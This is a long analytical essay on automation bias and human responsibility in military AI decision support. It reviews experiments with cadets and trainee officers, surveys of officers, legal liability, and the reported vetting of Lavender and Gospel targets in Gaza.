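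In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could have checked the AI's advice against the picture.

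| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Same error, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted (95% interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) |
| Coded as rejecting the AI's right answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

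The 18.2% and 8.3% error rates are the more useful ones because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. In a linear version of the model, the cadets' rate was 10.5 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 3.9, so the real gap could plausibly be from about 3 to 18 points. The range is so wide partly because the cadets made only 20 of these errors.

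The gap between the cadets and the public may be larger than it looks. Wrong advice can only cause an error when a person's own answer was right, and the cadets were probably right more often. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as they were during practice, the public gave up a correct answer about 35% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, and the cadets about 10% of the time. But the public's correct answers must often have been lucky guesses, and giving up a guess for a machine's answer is a much smaller fault than giving up something you can see.

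The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so an aversion rate of 45% of all rounds means people "rejected" correct advice about nine times in ten. That is impossible if the count includes only people whose first answer was wrong, since the cadets got just 23% wrong in practice. The count must include many people who already agreed with the AI and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice, but the published counts don't establish either conclusion.

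Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. The descriptions barely affected the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response in their favour, and paying attention to test results is a good habit, but the well-tested adviser in the experiment was wrong as often as the other one. An officer with this habit depends on the army or the manufacturer to describe the testing honestly.

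### Why the comparison cannot credit training

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) makes a causal claim, but the experiment did not train anyone. It compared two existing groups that differed in many ways besides their education.

West Point selects its students, who may have been more careful or better at the task before they arrived. Of the 529 cadets whom the course director invited, 236 took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and these volunteers may have been more interested in AI than their classmates. The civilians came from nine countries, and the adjusted model did not include nationality. They had also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising aircraft does not depend on the state of technology, and that the average person still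 knows little about AI. The first point is sound, but the task also measures willingness to believe an AI, which could well have changed after three years of using chatbots whose wrong answers sound confident.

Kahn and colleagues' own model gives little support to the idea that AI education explains the gap. The cadets scored much higher on AI background, but background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap remained after adjusting for it. Something else about the cadets may matter more, such as effort, eyesight or practice at following instructions. The researchers write that they can't prove training was responsible. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Randomly assigning people to training would better test whether it works.

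The cadets were also answering a survey in which a mistake hurt nobody. They had a few seconds for the first identification, but the survey took a median of 12 minutes. Real consequences might make people check more carefully, or make them more willing to share the responsibility with a machine, so it is unclear which way they would change the result.

### A simulated gunner's post in Australia

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested something closer to a real decision to fire. In 2024 they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners, using a remote weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run. They were to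 shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

In one scene the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and correct labels like those of object-recognition software, some had boxes and wrong labels, and the rest had no boxes or labels. The researchers compared how often the trainees made the decision that the rules of engagement required.

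Neither the presence of the labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. They say this challenges both optimists and pessimists, since both assume that soldiers will take notice of the software.

With 81 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the sharper footage of the second scene, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with slight harm or a substantial benefit. Correct labels also had little room to help in that scene, because the estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 95% of the time.

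The first scene was hard. Assuming an ordinary logistic model, the estimates for the sharper footage imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, so most of them shot a person holding a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of those mistakes if they had heeded it. If they really did ignore the labels, they avoided being misled by the wrong ones but also lost the benefit of the correct ones.

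### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Research on serving personnel most directly challenges the usual fear of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with a close replica of a real military targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

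*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is evidently the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

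This is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine to a colleague, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 85% of those that software proposes. They are more sceptical of the software, but they may still be approving most of its errors, because the two rates don't show whether the rejected 15% contains more than its share of wrong targets. The effect of the explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. More detail made people more willing to approve the software's targets, which is an improvement only if most of the additional approvals were correct.

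### What officers say they trust

Surveys of American officers also find more caution than the stereotype of the deferential soldier suggests. In October 2023 Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, questioned senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war, with randomly varied features, and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), these were some of the averages:

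| Feature of the technology | Average trust (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 (0.56–0.63) |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 (0.56–0.62) |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) |
| Highest level of civilian deaths | 0.47 (0.43–0.50) |
| International regulation | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 between the lowest level and the highest. One officer commented, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

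Lushenko (2024) wrote in an earlier summary, *Trust but verify*, that service members question the merits of teaming humans with machines. The averages indicate less doubt than that. Most are well above the neutral point of 0.5, so the typical officer had some trust in most of these technologies, including fully autonomous ones.

Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. But he measured officers' attitudes to a technology in general, which may not predict how they respond to a particular recommendation. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine had also said, when asked, that an alert alone was not enough. The officers surveyed could also see how many civilians the technology had killed, which an officer reviewing a proposed strike doesn't know yet.

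Low trust might not stop an officer from approving an attack. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, called it a serious problem that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them. The Canadian judges show how this can happen, since they thought little of risk-scoring software but liked that it protected them from blame.

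### Squaring these results with high deference elsewhere

The results probably differ partly because some participants could see more for themselves than others. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a brief glimpse, while the Australian trainees could watch the stranger throughout the clip and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. People seem to rely on advice more when they have less information of their own. In the nine-country experiment, participants who got no practice rounds right switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Participants switched only three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but many were already guessing in the easier ones.

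Another difference is that the Australian labels only identified objects, and the gunner decided what to do about them, whereas Skitka's aid gave instructions, which tend to produce more automation bias.

None of these experiments gave people time to become complacent. Ten aircraft or a dozen clips are too few to establish a machine's record of being right, and Bahner's work suggests that people who have never seen an aid fail are the least likely to check it. An officer who has approved several hundred sound recommendations in a month may be less likely to check the next one than a cadet who has just read that the software might be wrong.

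A better test would give serving targeting staff and civilians the same task, with software of known accuracy, over days rather than minutes. It would vary the quality of their own evidence and the number of cases per hour, and count rejections of correct and incorrect recommendations separately. If evidence and workload matter more than training, the cadets' advantage should shrink as the video gets worse and the number of cases per hour rises.

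## How a machine recommendation changes the sense of responsibility

Most explanations of automation bias concern what people believe about a machine, or how much effort they put into checking it. People may also defer to a machine because approving a recommendation feels less like making a decision, since the machine seems to share the blame. That would explain why the Canadian judges who thought little of risk-scoring software still liked the protection it gave them. It would also mean that telling officers how often the software is wrong is not enough to prevent this bias, since they may already know.

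### Moral buffers

A moral buffer is a layer of technology that makes the person using a weapon feel less responsible for its effects. Cummings, who ran the missile-retargeting experiment, introduced the idea in 2004 in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* and developed it two years later.

Part of Cummings's argument is about distance. A controller can direct a cruise missile at a target more than 1,000 miles away without seeing the people there. She compares this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% did when the person was somewhere else.

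People may also treat the computer as the one who decides. In one study, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. A doctor who follows APACHE, hospital software that predicts when further treatment would be futile, could come to feel that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. An officer who follows a machine's recommendation to attack a target could feel the same way.

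Cummings also shows a real missile-planning program, built on Microsoft Excel, in which a cheerful cartoon dog offers help to the officer planning the strike. She argues that such features make planning deaths feel like a game, but she has no evidence that the dog changed any planner's decision.

Milgram's result supports only the argument about distance, which applies equally to a bomber crew with a paper map. It doesn't show that a computer's recommendation makes people less careful when the distance stays the same. Refusing to hurt anyone is also different from noticing that a target is the wrong one. An operator who feels little about killing may still check identities carefully, out of professional pride or because missiles are expensive.

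### Responsibility along a chain of approvers

People often feel less responsible for a task when they share it with others. Psychologists call this "diffusion of responsibility", and they call the drop in effort that can follow "social loafing". Cummings thinks the computer may become another member of the group, so that people can shift responsibility to it as well as to their colleagues. She recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, though she acknowledges that researchers know little about how sharing a task through computers affects moral responsibility.

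The effect could be large when several people approve the same attack. Suppose that an analyst, a targeting officer and a commander would each catch 60% of the software's errors when working alone, and that their misses are independent. Together they would miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6% of the errors. But if each relies on the others and catches only 20%, together they would miss 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which is more than the 40% that one reviewer working alone would miss.

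These numbers are invented, but Skitka's simulator experiment gives some reason to worry. Her pairs of students made no fewer errors than students working alone. Diffusion of responsibility might explain this, although the co-pilots also had other work to do.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets the blame after an accident, whereas moral buffers and diffusion of responsibility concern how people feel beforehand. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when a system they only partly controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

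One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage still concentrated on the pilots.

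Elish finds the same pattern after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level. But when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. By the time those accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

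Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often it happens. The military record is mixed. After a Patriot battery shot down Nathan White's F/A-18, the Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director, but Central Command later decided against any disciplinary action.

If moral buffers and diffusion of responsibility are strong, operators would probably approve recommendations carelessly, because the outcome doesn't feel like their doing. Operators who expect to be blamed for the system's failures, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone", would probably be more defensive. They would check more, refer cases upward and reject anything doubtful. However, Elish did not test how the prospect of blame affects operators, and fear of blame could also make them follow the machine.

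Suppose an operator cares only about avoiding blame and thinks the machine is right with probability *q*. Let *F* be the blame for following it when it is wrong, and *O* the blame for overriding it when it is right. The expected blame is (1 − *q*)*F* for following the machine and *qO* for overriding it, so following has the lower expected blame whenever *q* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *O*).

If superiors blame operators equally for following a wrong recommendation and for overriding a correct one, operators follow the machine when they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. If overriding a correct recommendation brings four times as much blame, that threshold falls to 20%, and operators will approve many attacks they think are probably mistaken. If following a wrong recommendation brings four times as much, the threshold rises to 80%, and they will reject targets they think are probably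 correct. Fear of blame can therefore produce either rubber-stamping or excessive caution, depending on which mistake superiors punish more.

### Experiments on felt responsibility

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant military experiment, reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. They asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone pilots and decide whether to attack groups of enemies. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack, and others clearly ruled one out. In the "moral" scenarios, attacking put civilians or infrastructure at risk, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

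Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility for the decision from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

| Condition | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.22 |
| With AI | 69.11 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.26 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.82 |

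Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.002 for the AI and p = 0.01 for time). Ratings fell by about six points on a 200-point scale with the AI, so the participants still felt largely responsible. They also kept full control over whether to attack, so a real loss of control cannot explain the lower ratings.

Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified scenarios, 2% of the clearly unjustified ones and 60% of the moral ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI on these rates and do not report how often participants followed wrong advice. They suggest that the lower ratings under time pressure reflect overreliance on the AI, but the experiment didn't measure reliance directly.

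A larger civilian experiment tested how having fewer options affects people's sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each emergency had six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or blocked the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their responsibility.

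People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those with more than one. The reported test statistic implies a substantial effect, with the number of options accounting for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings. People with one option also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash.

The single-option group most resembles an officer under approval control, who can only accept or reject one proposal. Its members rejected the proposal in 22 of about 700 decisions, or roughly 3%. But the approvals weren't careless, since the AI's option was correct in the first nine rounds and rejecting it could not save the drone. This group made the best decisions, because the AI had removed all the wrong options.

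Whether the blame moved to the AI is less clear. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of options. The paper's abstract reports no change for the AI either, but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups without giving the direction of the difference. People may feel less responsible without holding anyone else more responsible.

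*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compares civilians and officer cadets who could disobey orders from a person. When they disobeyed, even to help someone, the cadets had a lower sense of agency than the civilians, meaning that they felt less in control of their own action. If overriding military software feels like disobeying an order, officers may also find it harder to see rejecting a recommendation as their own decision. However, nobody in that study used an AI, and the West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than young civilians did.

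### From weaker responsibility to wrong approvals

These experiments support the claim that people can feel less responsible when a machine advises them or limits their choices. They do not show that this feeling makes people approve wrong attacks. Time pressure reduced people's sense of responsibility in the Belgian experiment, and it made people worse at detecting an automated adviser's errors in a separate study by Tatasciore and Loft, which Salatino and colleagues summarise. A hurried targeting team could therefore feel less responsible and miss more errors without one causing the other.

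Some civilian research links delegation to worse conduct. In experiments with thousands of participants, people were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to an AI, according to Scientific American. In an experiment described in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who chose to involve an AI in dividing money with a recipient gave less. People who assigned more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it, but this is a correlation, and they may have assigned the responsibility afterwards to excuse their choice. In both cases people profited from behaviour they probably knew was selfish or dishonest, whereas an officer who accepts a wrong target usually gains nothing and believes the target is right.

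Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability on errors more directly in an experiment published in 2000, in which some participants had to justify their performance on simulated flights with an automated aid. Accountability reduced errors of both omission and commission and improved overall performance, as Cummings recounts. It worked when people were answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not for other goals.

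This pattern suggests that people who are held accountable put their effort into whatever they expect to explain. If accountability made them take the whole task more seriously, which goal they were accountable for should have mattered less. An officer who has to account for the number of targets processed in a shift may feel fully accountable without checking any of them more carefully.

The result also doesn't show that people made errors because they felt the machine shared the blame. Skitka and her colleagues attributed automation bias mainly to limited attention. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Skitka's team found only a weak link between errors of commission and a belief that computers make better decisions. Other causes are therefore possible, including a weaker sense of responsibility, but the finding isn't evidence for any particular one.

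Mosier and colleagues found that formal accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots, perhaps because they already felt accountable for their flying. Pilots who felt more accountable did check more, but this finding came from an analysis after the experiment, and conscientious people may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which reports an earlier series of studies, also relied on whether people felt accountable. Giving someone formal responsibility for an attack may therefore achieve little unless they also feel responsible and know what they will have to justify.

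### Criminal liability for trusting a wrong machine

Criminal law is the most severe way to hold an operator accountable, but it often depends on what the operator knew or intended. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, considers an armed drone that identifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle. The operator approves the attack, or fails to veto it, and the people in the car die. Whether the operator has committed a war crime depends on the mental state that the applicable law requires:

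| Mental state required | What the prosecution must show | An operator who honestly believed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | The operator knew the target was civilian and meant to attack it | Not liable |
| Recklessness | The operator foresaw a possible error and accepted the risk | Liable only if they foresaw it |
| Negligence | The operator fell below the care expected of a reasonable person | Liable if a reasonable person would have noticed the risk |
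| None (strict liability) | The operator committed the prohibited act | Liable |

The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under its statute, an honest mistake of fact excludes liability if it negates the required mental state, even if the mistake is unreasonable. Judges may, however, take a wildly unreasonable belief as a sign that the operator is lying. Automation bias therefore tends to protect the operator, because an operator who believes a machine's mistaken identification does not know that the targets are civilians.

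The scholar Tim McFarland has proposed reading "knowledge" more broadly to include wilful blindness, as when an operator suspects an error and deliberately avoids checking. Coco notes that the court has not adopted this reading in any decision. Even if it did, the prosecution might still fail to prove that the operator intended to attack civilians.

An operator could also approve an attack on a real military target after the software has failed to detect civilians nearby. The court's statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. To be guilty, the operator must actually have judged the harm to be excessive, and someone who trusted the software's estimate probably did not.

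Other courts have used a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. In the earlier pickup truck example, an operator who saw a family loading furniture, thought the label might be mistaken and approved anyway could be liable under this standard. An operator who never looked at the video and never doubted the label probably would not be, so the law would treat the operator who considered the evidence more harshly than the one who ignored it.

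Negligence avoids this result because it covers risks that the operator should have noticed but didn't. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence or strict-liability offences for attacks with automated weapons, perhaps with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He argues that this could encourage operators to take more care, citing the accountability experiments but acknowledging that their conclusion is disputed. Those experiments are a weak basis for a criminal law because the participants knew that they would have to explain their performance, whereas an operator in wartime may think prosecution is very unlikely.

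Prosecuting commanders instead of operators would not easily solve the problem. Under the usual reading of command responsibility, a commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. If the operator lacked the mental state for a war crime, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have proposed treating the subordinate's prohibited act as enough for the commander to be liable, but Coco finds no support for this in practice or case law.

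A negligence offence could also turn the operator into Elish's moral crumple zone. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code measures negligence against a reasonable person "in the actor's situation", so an operator who had ten seconds to decide and no video might escape conviction. But if the law applied only to operators, the officers who set the ten-second limit and withheld the video would escape conviction too.

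## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza: reported approvals in seconds

If an officer approves a strike after a few seconds, the fault may lie with the officer or with whoever set the time limit. Reports from Gaza describe such quick approvals on a large scale. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that they had approved people for bombing after barely checking a machine's output. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military says its analysts must verify every target independently. Even if both sides agreed that the checks were brief, the cause would still be uncertain, because automation bias is only one possible reason.

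### Two systems with different targets

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other fixed targets, while Lavender helps to identify people as suspected militants. However, *'A mass assassination factory'*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call, reported that the Gospel also recommended attacks on the homes of suspected militants. Sylvia (2025) writes that both systems produce profiles, which staff then analyse before any strike.

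That investigation drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It was mainly about the expanded bombing of homes and public buildings and the looser limits on civilian deaths, but it also described how the Gospel had sped up target production. The former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi had boasted that the new system produced 100 targets in a day in Gaza, where the military had once produced 50 a year. In the first 35 days of the war, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. One source said that the targeting staff worked from a checklist and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. A former officer said that a person looked at each target but did not need to spend long on it.

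Neither of them gave a time. The 20-second figure comes from the later reporting on Lavender, so it should not be applied to all 15,000 targets.

### From a score to an air strike

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, also for +972 and Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. They described the following process for suspected junior militants:

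1. Lavender compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known militants. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
2. Officers chose a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people.
3. An officer checked that the person was male.
4. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the person seemed to be at home.
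5. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit and chose a bomb, usually an unguided one.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 were wrongly on the list.

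With a sample of 300 people, the 95% interval for that estimate would run from about 87% to 93%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 mistakes. The meaning of "affiliated with Hamas" is a greater weakness than the sample size. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

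B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 90% of them are militants, and lowering it adds 5,000 people, of whom only 60% are militants. The longer list would be 80% accurate and contain 3,000 mistakes instead of 1,000. An officer who still believed the 90% figure would rely on the machine too much.

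The check for sex was based on the assumption that Hamas's military wing has no women, so any woman on the list must be an error. It could catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. According to B., phones that had passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes. When the target was a man, the check was a rubber stamp because it could not separate right recommendations from wrong ones, and B. said he had "zero added value as a human".

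B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. Fifty such checks take less than 17 minutes, so the number of targets alone does not explain the speed. He may have had many other duties, but his account suggests that the checks were short mainly because he had only one thing to look for.

One source put the limit on civilian deaths at 20 for each junior suspect, and another put it at 15. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. Many civilians could therefore die even if Lavender never made a mistake. If every target were a militant and five civilians died with each, civilians would make up 83% of the dead. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* reports the same share in an internal Israeli intelligence database. That database covers Gaza's dead in general, not only people killed in these strikes, so its figure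 cannot show how often Lavender was wrong.

The six officers were well placed to describe their own work and the orders they received, but not the average check across the whole army. Some of their claims also have more support than others. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, but only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds.

### The military's denial

The Guardian published testimony from the same six officers, as The Conversation notes, and Ynet then relayed the Guardian's report. The Guardian and Ynet reports therefore add no independent evidence.

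The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must independently examine the basis for identifying a target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It adds that staff must estimate civilian harm separately for each strike, and that being listed in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target.

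The claim that Lavender makes no predictions is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the military's own data science and AI centre. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Abraham reports that he also said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold.

The claim about procedure is harder to dismiss, because the rules may well require everything the military lists. But the officers were describing the first weeks of the war, when, they say, the army had loosened the rules. A description of the rules first published eight months after the war began does not show whether officers followed them in October 2023.

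Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) contrasts the press reports with a more favourable reading by Mimran and Dahan, who regard the tools as a very preliminary part of targeting. Lavender does come early in the process, but an early step can still determine the outcome, because an officer who later estimates civilian deaths or chooses a bomb is not checking whether the man in the house is a militant.

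### What the Washington Post found

The best independent evidence is Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which the NZ Herald republished. Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Many were anonymous, so some may also have spoken to Abraham.

According to Dwoskin, analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a target from the Gospel or Lavender. Before the war, they needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people said the military cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times, officers only had to confirm that the target was male.

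| | Abraham | Dwoskin | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A score from 1 to 100 | A percentage score | Cross-referenced intelligence, not a list of approved targets |
| Human check | For junior suspects, only that the target was male | Usually at least three minutes, but at times only the target's sex or nothing | Independent examination and a second officer's approval |
| Civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Up to 15 or 20, with changes over time | About 15, according to the group Breaking the Silence | No fixed number |

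Kahn and colleagues, citing Dwoskin's article, write that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". The article undermines the claim that 20 seconds was normal throughout the campaign, since the shortest vetting time it reports is nine times as long. But it also supports B.'s more important claim, that officers sometimes checked only the target's sex. The two times may not be comparable, because B. was describing one step, after which someone still had to consider civilian deaths, while Dwoskin's range may cover the whole vetting process.

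Kahn and colleagues add that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. This is more a different explanation for what B. described than a rebuttal of his account.

Dwoskin also reports how one unit estimated the number of civilians in about 50 buildings. Software compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower with the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, it showed a green light, and a commander could then consider bombing the building. Suppose that 4,000 of a district's 10,000 residents remain, but half of them are children without phones or adults whose batteries are dead. The software would count 2,000 people and show green at 20%, when the true figure was 40%. An officer who double-checked the arithmetic would not find the mistake, because it was in the formula. This is consistent with the finding by Human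 Rights Watch (2024) that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Later testimony adds detail but doesn't establish how common the short checks were. Serhan (2024) reported in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza* that officers sometimes deferred to programs that suggested targets. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officers had also caught serious errors, so at least some of them were checking more than a target's sex. In one case, software mistook a list of high-school exam candidates for a list of potential militants, which could have put about 1,000 teenagers at risk.

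### Overtrust, restrictive orders or an accepted error rate

If B.'s account is accurate for at least some officers and some weeks, one explanation is that those officers trusted Lavender too much. B. said that officers initially made sure "that the machine didn't get confused" but came to rely on it because it was usually right, which is how automation complacency would be expected to develop. He also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The machine "did it coldly", he said, and "that made it easier", so it seems to have been a moral buffer for him as well as something he trusted.

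Some Israeli personnel also appear to distrust such software. Some reserve officers have described analysts who would not accept a score alone and redid the work by hand unless a respected colleague had already reviewed the target. In the experiments by Shereshevsky and others, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software, but they were not working under wartime orders.

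According to Dwoskin, the reports that senior commanders received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human analyst. A commander who doesn't know that a machine produced a finding may give it too much weight as a result, but cannot be doing so out of deference to a machine.

A second explanation is that commanders set a rule that left officers almost nothing to check. Abraham's sources said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decision as an order. Officers who follow such an instruction will approve the same names however good they think the machine is. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' claims, makes the related point that people decide how much human oversight there is.

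This explanation does not excuse every officer. Dwoskin reports that analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, so they could see at least some contrary evidence. An officer who had time to look but chose not to because the score seemed good enough would show the weak form of automation bias, even under a permissive rule. Some junior officers also had considerable discretion. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. His reason was not a belief that Lavender was right about those people.

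Pressure to produce results did not begin with the software either. In the London Review of Books, a reservist described how his surveillance unit became a targeting unit after the war began. His commander wanted to show some success so military leaders would support the unit's work.

Commanders may have known that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten and accepted it. One source told Abraham that mistakes "were treated statistically". Another argued that verifying a junior suspect was not worth an intelligence officer's time. People who reason this way have decided to accept the deaths they expect from the machine's errors, rather than overestimating its reliability.

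A commander who thinks that Lavender is 99% accurate is wrong about a machine, and better information might change the commander's mind. If the commander knows that it is 90% accurate and bombs the houses anyway, that is a moral and legal choice, which more information about the error rate would not change. Calling this choice automation bias confuses two different mistakes, although Kahn and colleagues' definition leaves some room for doing so. It covers the importance of the task as well as the accuracy of the technology, so someone could argue that 90% is not reliable enough to justify a killing and that relying on Lavender is therefore still automation bias.

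The 90% figure may have been out of date. Commanders who lowered the threshold but kept assuming 90% accuracy would have gone from accepting a known risk to trusting the machine too much. The war may also have changed the system's accuracy. According to Dwoskin, frequent changes of address or phone number could raise a person's score. By late November 2023, about 1.7 million people in Gaza had been forced from their homes, so a sign that once set militants apart could have applied to almost anyone.

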